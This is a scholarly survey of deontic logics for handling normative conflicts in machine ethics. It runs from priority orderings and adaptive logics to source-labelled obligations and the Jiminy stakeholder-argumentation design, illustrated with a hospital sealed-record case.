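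Wright applies the method to a fatal shooting in self-defence. One rule forbids murder, while another permits force by a person under attack who has tried to retreat. The program gives two answers, one forbidding the shooting and one permitting it. Criminal law has long accepted self-defence, so Wright writes that exception into the rule on murder. The law is then determinate in this case, because only the permission remains. She also leaves the placeholder in the amended rule, so that later cases can add insanity, necessity or exceptions that nobody has yet considered.

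For the sealed record, the program would have the hospital choose whether to qualify the privacy rule or the duty to check. If the hospital chose safety, it might replace F(r | ¬c) with F(r | ¬c ∧ ¬t), which forbids opening an uncleared record unless a risky prescription is imminent. A ranking that put safety first would give the clinician the same instruction when t and ¬c hold. But in the ranked system the facts still trigger the privacy default, which a stronger default then defeats, whereas under the amended rule no prohibition applies to her at all. The ranked system therefore provides a basis for thinking that she owes the patient an explanation afterwards, which the amended rule does not. The amended rule has the advantage that a patient can read it to learn when the hospital may open his record, while a ranking may be hidden in software.

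### Where the priorities and exceptions come from

Horty's order < is an input to his logic, and so are the constraints of Piazza and Sabatini and the ruling that Wright requires. According to Olson and colleagues, designers of multi-agent systems commonly use three rules of thumb from law: prefer the more specific norm, the more recent norm, or the norm from the higher authority. None fits the sealed-record case well. Neither norm is more specific, because a risky prescription and a lack of clearance don't imply each other. Which rule is more recent is an accident of hospital administration. If the privacy rule came from a statute and the safety rule from a hospital manual, authority would settle the conflict, but privacy would then prevail however dangerous the drug was.

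The best reply is that nobody needs to supply the priorities and exceptions in advance. Jahn and colleagues think it infeasible to write rules that cover every situation a therapist may face, and they rely on the advisor to correct the system case by case. Wright similarly expects courts to qualify rules as new conflicts reach them. This is an attractive answer to the problem of 4,950 pairs, since most pairs of norms will never conflict in practice and need no ranking. Hospitals and courts already work in a similar way, reviewing what went wrong and amending the rule. The approach also answers part of Peterson's complaint that nobody can list every relevant circumstance beforehand.

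Case-by-case correction comes late. In the therapy example, the advisor objects after the assistant has done nothing for a patient who said he would hurt himself, so the new default helps only later patients. This approach suits errors that are frequent and reversible, such as a robot's mistakes in the kitchen. It is much less reassuring when the first error may be fatal, unless someone can supply the cases through simulations or review before deployment.

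A single correction also doesn't determine how broadly it should apply. The advisor objected to silence about a threat of self-harm, but the module learned that any foreseeable harm outranks the protection of any private data. Suppose that the assistant then reports a patient who plans to drink too much at a wedding, and the advisor objects again. Privacy should have prevailed here, but the order already ranks δ₃ above δ₁ and cannot also contain the reverse. The sensible repair is to rewrite the rules, dividing "harm is foreseeable" into serious and minor harm and giving each its own default. Horty's book also describes a version of his system in which the priorities are conclusions of defaults, so that they can vary with circumstances. Either way, someone has to specify which circumstances matter. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the resulting theory depends on the quality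 of the feedback.

Ranking rules cannot resolve some conflicts because both duties come from the same rule, as when "keep your promises" obliges someone to meet two friends at once. GRACE deliberately leaves different instances of one default unranked, so it would not resolve a conflict between two incompatible wishes from the same patient either. A designer could add a rule, such as preferring the earlier promise, but she would need a reason to think that promise mattered more.

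Corrections can also address the wrong problem. Suppose the clinician's software opens a record when nobody knows whether access is cleared, and the patient turns out to have refused consent. A reviewer who concludes that the software undervalued privacy may rank the privacy default above the safety default. The next time clearance is unknown, the software will open the record again, because nothing will trigger the privacy default. To change its behaviour, the reviewer would have to add a rule about what to do in ignorance, one that makes the absence of recorded clearance itself a reason not to open the record. A judgment about the relative importance of safety and privacy does not supply that rule.

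## Logics in which a conflict can stand

Ranking or rewriting rules takes time, and someone has to notice the conflict first. Until someone resolves it, the hospital's rules both require and forbid opening the record, and software that describes those rules accurately must be able to express the conflict without failing.

Lawmakers often produce conflicts without meaning to. *Two Adaptive Logics of Norm-Propositions* (Beirlaen and Straßer, 2012) quotes Alchourrón and his fellow legal theorist Eugenio Bulygin, who point out that a civil code usually contains four to six thousand provisions. The same authority enacts them all at once, so it would be surprising if none of them conflicted. People also live under several bodies of rules, such as the law, their religion and their own promises, and nobody is responsible for making these agree. If software drops the losing norm without saying so,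 its description of the rules becomes false. It would report to a patient that no hospital rule protects his sealed record, even though he can read that rule in the hospital's policy.

A conflict also differs from a contradiction, such as an animal being both a dog and a cat, because a conflict can actually occur. In *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, Robaldo and Pozzato imagine one rule that orders people to leave a building when there is danger inside and another that orders them to stay when there is danger outside. If a fire breaks out during a sandstorm, everyone in the building has to break one of the rules.

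Robaldo and Pozzato work from three requirements that Goble set out in a 2013 survey of conflict-tolerant logics. Conflicting obligations should be consistent, they should not cause deontic explosion, and the logic should still account for ordinary arguments that seem valid. A very weak logic easily meets the first two requirements. Meeting the third as well is harder, and Nair's result shows that every solution has some drawback.

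### Minimal deontic logic

Standard deontic logic gives each situation one set of acceptable worlds. In minimal deontic logic, which Brian Chellas set out in his 1980 textbook *Modal Logic*, a situation can have several such sets. We can think of each set as the worlds that satisfy one standard, such as the hospital's safety policy or its privacy policy. O(A) is true if A holds in every world of at least one set. No set is empty, so no single standard requires the impossible.

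Suppose c is false in the sealed-record case. The clinician opens the record in every world the safety policy accepts and leaves it shut in every world the privacy policy accepts, so O(r) and O(¬r) are both true. But O(r ∧ ¬r) is false, because there is no world in which she does both. Aggregation therefore fails, and it is the step on which the explosion depends when axiom D is absent. The derivation that uses D fails too, because the logic replaces D with the weaker principle that a contradiction is never obligatory, ¬O(A ∧ ¬A). The two principles are equivalent in standard deontic logic only because aggregation turns O(A) and O(¬A) into O(A ∧ ¬A).

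In *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation*, Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte (2010) find it natural to let conflicts stand when people live under several normative systems. Two such systems can conflict even if neither requires anyone to do the impossible. The paper starts from Goble's logic P, which differs from minimal deontic logic only in making every logical truth obligatory.

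These logics give the wrong answer about Smith, the religious objector. Let f be "Smith fights in the army" and s "Smith does civilian service". His duties to his country and his religion are O(f ∨ s) and O(¬f), and a logic should let us infer O(s). Horty used this inference as a test for deontic logics in 1994, and many logicians have followed him. Minimal deontic logic fails the test. Suppose the country's set of acceptable worlds contains one world in which Smith fights and one in which he serves, and the religion's set contains only a world in which he does neither. Then f ∨ s holds throughout the country's set and ¬f throughout the religion's set, but s holds throughout neither, so O(s) is false. Inferring O(s) requires combining the two duties, and the logic never combines duties, even when they are compatible.

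Goble's first remedy was to add a second operator. O∃(A) means that A is obligatory under at least one standard, and O∀(A) means that A is obligatory under every standard. O∀ obeys standard deontic logic, including aggregation, and a further axiom links the operators: O∀(A → B) → (O∃(A) → O∃(B)). "Fight or serve" is equivalent to "if Smith does not fight, he serves". So if every standard that applies to Smith requires him to fight or serve, then O∀(¬f → s) holds. The axiom then lets us derive O∃(s) from O∃(¬f).

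This works only if somebody already knows that the country's demand holds under every standard. Meheus and colleagues object that this gets the order backwards, since much of the work in a complicated case is finding the conflicts. If a programmer overlooks a conflict and writes both obligations with O∀, the explosion returns.

Another remedy is to let O(A) and O(B) combine only when A ∧ B is permitted, that is, when there is no duty to avoid it. This deals with van Fraassen's paradox, in which O(r ∨ b) combines with O(¬r) for an arbitrary b. The conjunction of r ∨ b and ¬r is equivalent to b ∧ ¬r, which is not permitted because O(r) implies O(r ∨ ¬b), a duty to avoid b ∧ ¬r. But under this restriction we must prove that Smith is permitted to serve without fighting before we can conclude that he ought to. His two duties don't establish this permission, because in an ordinary deductive logic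 we can't infer that a contrary duty is absent merely because none is stated.

### Paraconsistent deontic logic

A paraconsistent logic can keep aggregation because a contradiction in it does not entail everything. *A Survey of Paraconsistent Logics* (Middelburg, 2011) describes a deontic logic built on Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, in which a sentence can have the value "true", "false" or "both". Negation swaps "true" and "false" and leaves "both" unchanged. A conjunction is "true" if each part is "true", "false" if at least one part is "false", and "both" otherwise. A sentence holds if its value is "true" or "both".

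O(A) is true if A is true in every acceptable world, false if A is false in at least one, and "both" otherwise. Suppose for simplicity that there is only one acceptable world. Then O(A) has the same value as A in that world, and "r is obligatory and r is forbidden" has the following values.

| r in the acceptable world | ¬r | O(r) | O(¬r) | O(r) ∧ O(¬r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | false | false |
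| false | true | false | true | false |
| both | both | both | both | both |

The conflict holds only in the last row. Let B be "the clinician burns down the post office", and let B be false in the acceptable world. O(B) is then false although O(r) and O(¬r) both hold, so the conflict does not explode. Aggregation still works, since r ∧ ¬r and O(r ∧ ¬r) both have the value "both", but (r ∧ ¬r) → B is not a theorem. In this logic, an implication whose first part holds takes the value of its second part, which here is "false".

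Axiom D still holds, which is surprising for a logic that tolerates conflicts. In the last row O(¬r) has the value "both", so ¬O(¬r) does too, and O(r) → ¬O(¬r) holds. Opening the record is therefore both forbidden and not forbidden. This contradiction causes no problems within the logic, but it describes a rulebook poorly. The hospital's rules contain a prohibition that applies to the clinician, and someone who asks whether they do should be told "yes", not "yes and no". The acceptable world is also peculiar, because in it the clinician both opens the record and leaves it shut. In standard deontic logic we read an acceptable world as a way things could go, but we can read this one only as a description of what the norms require.

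Given O(r) and O(¬r), the logic derives a formula that Middelburg reads as "r is deontically inconsistent". A program could detect conflicts by searching for such formulas. Middelburg also says that logicians had not studied paraconsistent deontic logics extensively at the time.

Smith's two duties don't entail O(s) in this logic either. Suppose that in the single acceptable world, f has the value "both" and s the value "false". A disjunction is false only if each part is false, so f ∨ s has the value "both", as does ¬f. His two duties therefore hold, but O(s) is false. We can aggregate the duties into O((f ∨ s) ∧ ¬f), but we can't derive O(s) from this because disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B, is invalid in this logic. The reason is that f ∨ s might hold only because f has the value "both", as it would if Smith also had a duty to fight. He has no such duty,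 but the inference is invalid even without one.

### Adaptive logics

Both of these logics restrict what can be inferred from every duty, although only conflicting duties require it. An adaptive logic applies the stronger rules until a conflict appears, then withdraws the conclusions that depended on the conflicting duties. Logicians at Ghent University, including Meheus, Beirlaen and Straßer, have developed several logics of this type. Each consists of a weak base logic, a list of the formulas that count as abnormal, and a strategy for handling abnormalities.

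Meheus and colleagues take Goble's logic with two operators as their base. They read O∃ as a prima facie duty and O∀ as a duty all things considered, and they treat every prima facie duty as a duty all things considered unless the premises prevent it. In outline, the reasoning about Smith goes like this:

1. O∃(f ∨ s). This is the premise about his country.
2. O∃(¬f). This is the premise about his religion.
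3. O∀(f ∨ s), from step 1, assuming that no other duty conflicts with it.
4. O∀(¬f), from step 2, on the same assumption.
5. O∀(s), from steps 3 and 4, by aggregation and closure.

No one has to specify which premises are safe. Suppose we now learn that Smith promised his dying father that he would fight. This adds the premise O∃(f), which means that under at least one standard, he fights in every acceptable world. Not every standard can then require ¬f, so step 4 was wrong, and both it and step 5 are withdrawn. A proof in an adaptive logic can therefore lose earlier lines as new ones are added.

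The logic of Meheus and colleagues keeps both of Nair's patterns of inference but gives up the principle that extra premises never cancel a conclusion. I think this is the best of the three trade-offs, because people also withdraw such conclusions when they hear of a new duty. When no duties conflict, the logic has the same consequences as standard deontic logic.

When c is false, O∃(r) rules out O∀(¬r), and O∃(¬r) rules out O∀(r), so the clinician has no all-things-considered duty either to open the record or to leave it shut. Aggregation applies only to all-things-considered duties, so it does not apply to the two that conflict. Her other duties are unaffected. If she must also confirm the patient's identity and write down the dose, the logic lets us combine these into one duty to do both, which minimal deontic logic does not.

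A careless version of this procedure would still explode. By closure, O∃(r) implies O∃(r ∨ b) and O∃(¬r) implies O∃(¬r ∨ b), for any b. Neither of these weaker duties directly contradicts another duty. If both were accepted for that reason, they could be combined into O∀((r ∨ b) ∧ (¬r ∨ b)), which implies O∀(b). The definition of an abnormality must cover such cases. Meheus and colleagues maintain that their logic validates no form of deontic explosion.

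They also argue that a conflict can involve more than two obligations. Bob has promised John an invitation to his birthday party, promised Peter one too, and promised his girlfriend not to invite both, because they quarrel. He can keep any two of these promises but not all three. A hospital that checked its norms two at a time would miss this kind of conflict.

What remains of a duty after a conflict depends on how it was formalised. In another of Horty's examples, you ought to visit your parents over the holidays and notify them of the visit, and you ought to do the same for your spouse's parents, but you cannot visit both couples. The adaptive logic implies that you ought to notify both, which is absurd if you can only visit one. Meheus and colleagues attribute this to the formalisation. They argue that the duty to notify depends on the visit, and that writing it as a conditional removes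 the unwanted conclusion. They contrast this case with that of a parent whose son and daughter are getting married on the same day in different parts of the country. She cannot attend both weddings, but she can and should buy both presents. Their reply seems right to me, but it means that the logic relies on a programmer to notice when one duty depends on another.

### Conflicts, gaps and reports about norms

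"You ought to open the record" can be an order or a report that some rulebook contains such an order. Beirlaen and Straßer call the order a "norm" and the report a "norm-proposition". Ordering a clinician both to open the record and to leave it shut is a mistake, but a report that the hospital has issued both orders may be accurate. Alchourrón and Bulygin concluded that norms and norm-propositions need separate logics.

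This removes part of the disagreement with Wright, who demands consistency only of the law that a state enforces. A system for finding faults in the law has to report the law as it stands, including its contradictions, and the authority that Wright wants to settle them can use that report.

Rulebooks have gaps, where no norm covers an act, as well as conflicts, where an agent cannot satisfy two norms together. Suppose no hospital rule mentions asking a patient's previous doctor which drugs the patient takes. The clinician is then permitted to ask only in the sense that nothing forbids it, which Beirlaen and Straßer call a weak permission. The clinician has no positive permission, which requires a norm that permits the act or other norms from which such a permission follows. Beirlaen and Straßer define a gap as a case where an act is neither positively permitted nor forbidden.

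Criminal law closes such gaps with the principle that whatever the law does not forbid is permitted. This principle resembles the closed-world assumption, applied to norms instead of facts. It protects citizens from punishment for acts that no law forbade. It is less attractive for a machine that handles medical data, where a missing rule may only mean that nobody foresaw the situation.

Beirlaen and Straßer's basic logic, LNP, can represent both conflicts and gaps. Outside the deontic operators, negation is classical, so there either is or is not a norm that requires r. This avoids the "yes and no" answer of Middelburg's logic. Inside the operators the logic uses a weaker negation, which I will write as ∼. In an acceptable world, r and ∼r receive their truth values independently of each other, so there are four possible combinations. With one acceptable world, they mean the following:

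| r | ∼r | What the rulebook contains |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | A norm that requires r |
| false | true | A norm that forbids r |
| true | true | A conflict about r |
| false | false | A gap about r |

This is in effect a four-valued treatment of the content of norms, in which "neither" means that there is no norm, not that someone lacks knowledge. Middelburg also describes annotated logics, a family that V. S. Subrahmanian began, which can use the same four values to describe what someone believes about a sentence. In that use, "neither" means that the person has no information about the sentence. Programmers have applied these logics to inconsistent databases and robot control, but Middelburg wrote in 2011 that there seemed to be no published deontic logic based on them.

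A programmer who confused the two meanings could cause harm. Suppose nobody knows whether the patient has consented. The rulebook has no gap, because it contains F(r | ¬c), which may well apply. If the software still enters "neither" for r and treats whatever is not forbidden as permitted, it will open the record. A machine in the clinician's position needs separate ways to represent the absence of a rule and uncertainty about whether a rule applies.

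LNP allows aggregation and still avoids explosion, but its weak negation blocks even more ordinary reasoning than Priest's logic does. Smith's argument fails, as does the inference from "if you use the drug, you must record it" and "you must not record it" to "you must not use the drug", with both rules read as duties. Beirlaen and Straßer therefore build two adaptive logics on top of LNP. These treat conflicts and gaps as abnormalities and assume that the rulebook contains neither until the premises show otherwise. This restores Smith's argument as long as no conflict about fighting is found.

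### A legal ontology that flags conflicts

Robaldo and Pozzato have implemented some of these ideas in software. They wrote an ontology, a shared vocabulary with rules of inference, in an extended form of RDF, the standard format for exchanging data on the web. RDF represents each fact as a triple of subject, property and object. They complain that in nearly all the logics Goble surveyed, a conflict looks like any other consistent formula, so nothing alerts lawmakers to it. Adaptive logics are the exception because they list conflicts as abnormalities. The ontology adds an explicit triple stating that one norm conflicts with another, and a simple query can find all such triples.

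It follows the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen in defining a conflict through violation. Two norms conflict if someone who complies with one of them, or makes use of it when it is a permission, thereby violates the other. Kelsen distinguished three types:

- In a bilateral conflict, complying with either norm violates the other, as when John must leave the building and must also stay.
- In a unilateral conflict, John has permission to leave and is also forbidden to leave. If he leaves, he violates the prohibition, but if he stays, he violates nothing.
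- In a partial conflict, the norms agree about the act and disagree about some detail of it, as when John must pay in cash and must also pay by card.

Many conflict-tolerant logics have trouble when a permission conflicts with an obligation. Meheus and colleagues describe Yilmaz, whose religion forbids alcohol while his country's law permits it. If d is "Yilmaz drinks", we have O(¬d) and P(d). But P(d) is defined as ¬O(¬d), so the two contradict each other, and even Goble's logic P explodes. Meheus and colleagues instead write the religious norm as O∃(¬d) and the legal permission as ¬O∀(¬d), which means only that not every standard forbids drinking. LNP makes permission an independent operator. Robaldo and Pozzato keep the usual link between obligation and permission, but they remove the rule that "permitted" and "not permitted" together yield a contradiction, and report a conflict instead.

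A single rule does the reporting. It looks for an act that is permitted and is a special case of an act that is not permitted. For the clinician, when c is false, the steps are:

1. O(r) implies P(r), because whatever is obligatory is permitted.
2. O(¬r) implies ¬P(r).
3. Every act counts as a case of itself, so the system records that P(r) and ¬P(r) are in conflict.

The rule depends on which act is more specific. If John must pay £3 but may not pay in cash, there is no conflict, because he can pay by card. There is a conflict if he must pay the £3 in cash, because every way of complying with that duty violates the prohibition. Olson and colleagues relied on a similar point in their example of a cook who avoids a conflict between two apparently opposed instructions by making an omelette.

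Facts about the world can also force John to break a rule. If he has to pay £3 at a parking meter that accepts only cash, and the government has prohibited cash payments, he cannot obey both rules, although he could at most other meters. This is an ordinary conflict under Goble's definition, which requires that an agent can fulfil each duty but not all of them together. Robaldo and Pozzato prefer to represent the physical constraint separately, partly because it may be a reason not to punish John. The distinction would also matter to a hospital, which would need to redraft policies that conflict with each other but might only need to replace a machine that makes a rule impossible to obey.

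If the hospital's safety rule merely permitted staff to open the record, the clinician would face a unilateral conflict. She could leave the record shut without violating either norm, so that would be the obvious choice for a cautious machine. But the actual safety rule requires staff to open the record, so leaving it shut would violate that rule.

The ontology also distinguishes access that is not cleared from access whose clearance is unknown. RDF treats a missing triple as unknown, not false. Robaldo and Pozzato (2024) stress this in an earlier version of their paper, and they explicitly mark triples they mean to be false. If the hospital's prohibition requires ¬c, the system will derive the prohibition only when somebody has recorded that access is not cleared, so an empty field in the consent register will not produce a conflict.

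### When the rules mention a third option

The ontology blocks explosion by rejecting disjunction introduction, the inference from A to "A or B". Most paraconsistent logics instead reject disjunctive syllogism, so they cannot validate Smith's argument. Robaldo and Pozzato keep disjunctive syllogism as an axiom that derives O(A) from O(A ∨ B) and O(¬B), which makes Smith's argument valid. They reject disjunction introduction partly for practical reasons, since an unrestricted version would add endless disjunctions to the database. They admit that the choice remains an open problem.

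This choice matters if we add a rule to the sealed-record case. Suppose the hospital also requires the clinician to open the record or phone the patient's pharmacist when a prescription is risky. Let q be "she phones the pharmacist". With c false, the clinician now has O(r), O(¬r) and O(r ∨ q). Most people would tell her to phone the pharmacist, since the hospital has given this as an alternative to opening the record and nothing prevents it.

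In minimal deontic logic the new rule makes no difference, because O(r) already implies O(r ∨ q), just as it implies O(r ∨ p) for any other act p, however unrelated. An adaptive logic built on that base could derive a duty to phone from the hospital's disjunction only if it had a way to distinguish that disjunction from the irrelevant ones that also follow from O(r).

In the ontology, O(r) does not imply O(r ∨ q), so the rule about the pharmacist adds information. Together with O(¬r) it implies O(q), and nothing implies a duty to burn down the post office. Some harmless inferences are also lost. For example, a duty to phone the pharmacist no longer implies a duty to phone the pharmacist or the previous doctor. For a machine that advises the clinician, losing these inferences seems to matter less than being able to recommend the call. If the pharmacist knows what the patient takes, the clinician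 may be able to prescribe safely without opening the record, although she will not have done what O(r) requires.

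## The view that a conflict records a disagreement

In many of the examples so far, the two sides of a conflict come from different parties. Smith's country tells him to fight or serve, and his religion forbids him to fight. "Obligatory and forbidden" may then be shorthand for "obligatory according to one party and forbidden according to another", which is not a contradiction. If so, we can describe the conflict by recording which party requires what, without ranking the rules or weakening the logic.

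### Putting the source into the formula

Suppose that in the sealed-record case c is false, the hospital requires the record to be opened, and the law forbids opening it. Write Oₕ(A) for "the hospital requires A" and Oₗ(A) for "the law requires A". We then replace O(r) and O(¬r) with Oₕ(r) and Oₗ(¬r).

Each operator can obey standard deontic logic. The hospital and the law each have their own set of acceptable worlds, so both formulas can be true. Neither derivation of deontic explosion works. Under axiom D, Oₕ(r) implies ¬Oₕ(¬r), which doesn't contradict Oₗ(¬r) because it concerns only the hospital. Aggregation combines only duties with the same label, so it yields no duty to do the impossible unless a single source imposes both duties.

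The clinician still has the same practical problem. No world belongs to both sets, so whatever she does, she violates a requirement of the hospital or of the law.

Minimal deontic logic also allows both duties to hold, but its formula O(r) doesn't show which standard requires r. In *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic*, Faroldi, Ghari and colleagues (2021) point out this omission and use formulas of the form t : A, where t names the reason or standard that makes A obligatory.

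Like minimal deontic logic, labels have the drawback of blocking the conclusion that Smith ought to do civilian service. Neither his country nor his religion alone requires it, and the labels prevent the two demands from being combined.

Beirlaen and Straßer (2012), in *Nonmonotonic reasoning with normative conflicts in multi-agent deontic logic*, object that the same authority can issue both of the conflicting norms at the same time. Even if we divide the hospital into a safety office and a privacy office and label their rules separately, one office can still contradict itself. Beirlaen and Straßer conclude that a logic able to represent every conflict must give up some theorem of standard deontic logic.

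### Labelling the agent who must act

Beirlaen and Straßer keep a single operator O and label the action instead. Their formula □ᵢA means that agent i brings about A, so O□ᵢA means that i ought to bring about A. The label can also stand for a group whose members act together. This gives them a way to separate several kinds of conflict:

| Kind of conflict | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within one agent | O□ᵢA and O□ᵢ¬A | The clinician must open the record and must keep it shut |
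| Between agents | O□ᵢA and O□ⱼ¬A | Antigone must bury her brother, and Creon must keep him unburied |
| Between groups | O□ₘA and O□ₙ¬A | The pharmacy team must get the record opened, and the records office must keep it shut |
| Between obligation and permission | O□ᵢA and P□ᵢ¬A | A man's religion forbids him to drink, and the law permits it |

In Sophocles' *Antigone*, Creon outlaws the burial of Antigone's brother because he was a traitor, while Antigone has a religious and family duty to bury him. A servant who had to help both of them would have incompatible duties, although neither Creon nor Antigone does.

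In standard deontic logic, the two duties are inconsistent even with the labels, which show who must act but leave both duties under the same O. If Antigone brings about the burial, then the burial happens, so □ᵢB implies B. By closure, O□ᵢB implies O(B). In the same way, Creon's duty O□ⱼ¬B implies O(¬B), and axiom D then gives a contradiction. Beirlaen and Straßer therefore adopt a paraconsistent negation and, as they do for norm-propositions, build an adaptive logic on top of it.

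The adaptive logic has a cautious and a bold version. Suppose the clinician must phone the previous doctor or ask the patient, must phone the pharmacist or ask the patient, and must not make either call. Another norm, however, permits her to make at least one of the calls. She can fulfil all her duties by asking the patient. The cautious version doesn't derive a duty to ask, because the permission casts doubt on the ban on each call. The bold version assumes that the conflict affects only one of the calls. Whichever call that is, the ban on the other still holds, so the duty to make that other call or ask the patient yields a duty to ask.

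Group duties in this framework don't pass down to individual members. If the hospital obliges the clinical team to check the record together, it doesn't follow that the clinician must open it alone. Duties don't pass up to larger groups either. Beirlaen and Straßer imagine a manager with two divorced employees who no longer speak to each other. She can consistently require that one of them do a task and forbid them to do it together, although many logics of action would make her instructions contradictory.

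The notation also covers orders to give orders. O□ᵢO□ⱼA means that i ought to impose on j a duty to bring about A. If one regulator tells the hospital to order its staff to open such records and another tells it to order them to leave the records shut, the hospital has conflicting duties. The clinician has conflicting duties only if the hospital passes on both orders.

### Duties owed to different people

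A duty can also be labelled with the person to whom it is owed. In *The Manchester Twins*, Frijters and De Coninck (2021) call this a directed obligation and illustrate it with a real case. Conjoined twins known publicly as Jodie and Mary were born in Manchester in August 2000. Mary's heart and lungs barely functioned, so she depended on Jodie's. Doctors predicted that without an operation both girls would die, probably before their first birthday. If surgeons separated them, Jodie could expect a long and nearly normal life, but Mary would die during the operation. The parents refused consent, but the Court of Appeal allowed the operation. It took place that November, and Mary died while Jodie survived.

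Frijters and De Coninck simplify the case by replacing the medical team with one doctor. Let x be "the doctor separates the twins", and write Oᴶ(A) for "the doctor owes it to Jodie that A" and Oᴹ(A) for the same duty to Mary. The conflict arises as follows:

1. A doctor owes it to each of her patients to benefit that patient's health.
2. Jodie and Mary are both her patients.
3. Benefiting Jodie requires the operation, so Oᴶ(x).
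4. Benefiting Mary requires not operating, so Oᴹ(¬x).

Naming the person to whom the doctor owes each duty separates the two duties, but naming the source of the rule wouldn't, because both come from one reasonable rule.

In another of their examples, a patient with cystic fibrosis needs a blood transfusion to survive but refuses it because he is a Jehovah's Witness. His doctor owes it to him both to benefit his health and to respect his autonomy, so naming the person to whom each duty is owed doesn't distinguish the two incompatible duties. A logic can then represent the conflict only if it doesn't aggregate duties owed to the same person. The sealed-record case may well be similar. The clinician's duty to check for dangerous drugs and her duty of confidentiality both protect the patient, and she arguably owes both to him.

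Normally, if a doctor owes it to a patient to do something, she ought to do it. Frijters and De Coninck represent this plain "ought" with a second operator. It is meant to guide action, so plain obligations can never contradict each other. If every directed obligation implied a plain one, the doctor would have a plain duty to operate and a plain duty not to, and any statement would follow from the contradiction. Frijters and De Coninck therefore infer a plain obligation from a directed one only by default, when no conflict prevents it.

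The simplest version of this default blocks too much. Suppose the doctor also owes it to a third patient, Ann, to set her broken arm, and let q be "the doctor sets Ann's arm". By closure, she owes x ∨ ¬q to Jodie and ¬x ∨ ¬q to Mary. If both became plain duties, they would imply a plain duty not to set the arm. These two duties and the duty to Ann therefore cannot all become plain, and nothing in the simple version exempts the duty to Ann from being blocked. A dispute about the twins would then leave the doctor with no plain duty to Ann, who has nothing to do with them. Frijters and De Coninck refine the default to avoid this.

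### Stakeholders who argue

Smith's case showed that a machine may have to combine demands from different sources. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes a component that does this, named after the cricket who is Pinocchio's conscience. Each stakeholder, a party with a say in the machine's conduct, supplies norms in advance. The machine builds arguments from these norms and works out which of them survive attacks from the others.

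Their example is a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. It can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders supply these arguments:

- The parents argue that the house should tell them and, having told them, should not call the police.
- The law requires a call to the police, because a minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law.
- The manufacturer argues against reporting customers unless the law requires it.
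- The teenager argues that smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal.

Arguments can attack one another in three ways. The parents' argument and the legal argument rebut each other, because their conclusions are incompatible. The teenager undercuts the legal argument by denying that the smoking counts as illegal, without disputing that he smoked. A sensor reading that shows he was smoking for fun undermines his argument, which depends on the assumption that he had a medical purpose.

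The teenager's argument therefore fails, and two extensions remain. One contains the legal argument, and the other contains the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments. To choose between them, the 2018 design ranks values, with legality at the top and health at the bottom. If the machine compares the highest value on each side, it calls the police. If it compares the lowest, the result is a tie, because health is the lowest value on both sides.

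Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, drop this general ranking because the stakeholders may not agree on one. The new version uses three types of norm. Regulative norms impose obligations, permissive norms state exceptions, and constitutive norms specify what counts as what, as when a signature counts as a contract. An argument for a permission defeats an argument for a contrary obligation, but not the reverse. Jiminy then looks for a dilemma at up to four levels, which Liao and colleagues also list in a short summary of the paper:

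1. It works out what each stakeholder's norms imply separately and compares the results.
2. It puts all the arguments together and lets them attack one another. Each argument still uses the norms of only one stakeholder.
3. It pools the norms, so that a single argument can draw on several stakeholders.
4. It applies norms of its own about which stakeholder should prevail in the circumstances.

It stops at the first level where it finds no dilemma. The step to level 3 matters because stakeholders know different things. In an example about a smart speaker, the manufacturer's norms establish that a company registered in Norway does business there, and the law requires companies that do business in Norway to comply with European data protection rules. Given only that the company is registered in Norway, neither set of norms implies by itself that the company must comply, but the two together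 do.

### The patient, the hospital and the law

Suppose the patient has refused consent, but the drug interaction could kill him within hours. Access is cleared if this danger counts as an emergency. The stakeholders have supplied these norms:

- Hospital: if the prescription is risky, open the record. A threat to life within hours counts as an emergency.
- Law: if the patient has refused consent, leave the record shut. In an emergency, staff may open it.
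- Patient: leave my record shut.

| Level | What Jiminy considers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each party's norms separately | The hospital requires opening; the law and the patient forbid it |
| 2 | All the arguments together | Two extensions, one for opening and one against |
| 3 | Arguments that combine norms | One extension, which requires opening |

At level 1, the law's exception has no effect because the law doesn't define an emergency. At level 2, the hospital's argument and the two opposing arguments defeat each other. The two-to-one split doesn't matter because Jiminy doesn't decide by majority. At level 3, the hospital's definition of an emergency triggers the law's exception. The resulting permission defeats both arguments for leaving the record shut, so only the duty to open it remains.

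The conflict at the earlier levels came from missing information, since one party had the definition and another had the exception. Nobody lacked a fact about the patient's body or his wishes. If the law instead had its own, narrower definition, under which the danger was not an emergency, the two definitions would defeat each other and the dilemma would return at level 3. More tests on the patient wouldn't help, because the parties would agree about the danger and disagree about how to classify it.

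Labels also let the clinician see whose view is missing and whom to ask. If nobody has asked the patient, the system has neither Oₚ(r) nor Oₚ(¬r), where p stands for the patient. A programmer shouldn't take the absence of both formulas to mean that the patient is indifferent.

### What the clinician ought to do

One objection is that labelling each obligation with its source doesn't tell the clinician what to do. If she asks whether to open the record and learns that the hospital requires it and the law forbids it, she still doesn't know whether to open it.

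Defenders of labels can reply that describing a disagreement and deciding it are separate tasks, and that people should be able to see who made the decision. Frijters and De Coninck use different operators for the two tasks, so when duties to different people conflict, neither duty automatically becomes what the doctor ought to do. In the real case, the English court had to make that decision, and it did so in a published judgment that anyone can criticise. The court permitted the operation, but this didn't imply that the doctors owed Mary nothing.

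Jiminy makes the decision at level 4, for example with a norm that the law prevails when someone's life is at risk. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes this as a last resort and suggests that arguments make the result easier to explain. Liao and colleagues add that labels let people see which stakeholder supported a decision, and that designers can add or remove stakeholders during a machine's lifetime. However, they take the norms at level 4 as given, and whoever writes those norms has considerable power over the other stakeholders.

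The reply is persuasive, but it isn't fully true of Jiminy, which makes some choices between stakeholders before level 4. Under its definitions, a permission defeats a contrary obligation regardless of who supplied either. If the hospital added the norm "staff may open any record", this permission would defeat both the law's prohibition and the patient's refusal at level 2. Jiminy would detect no dilemma and would never check whether the hospital has the authority to override the law.

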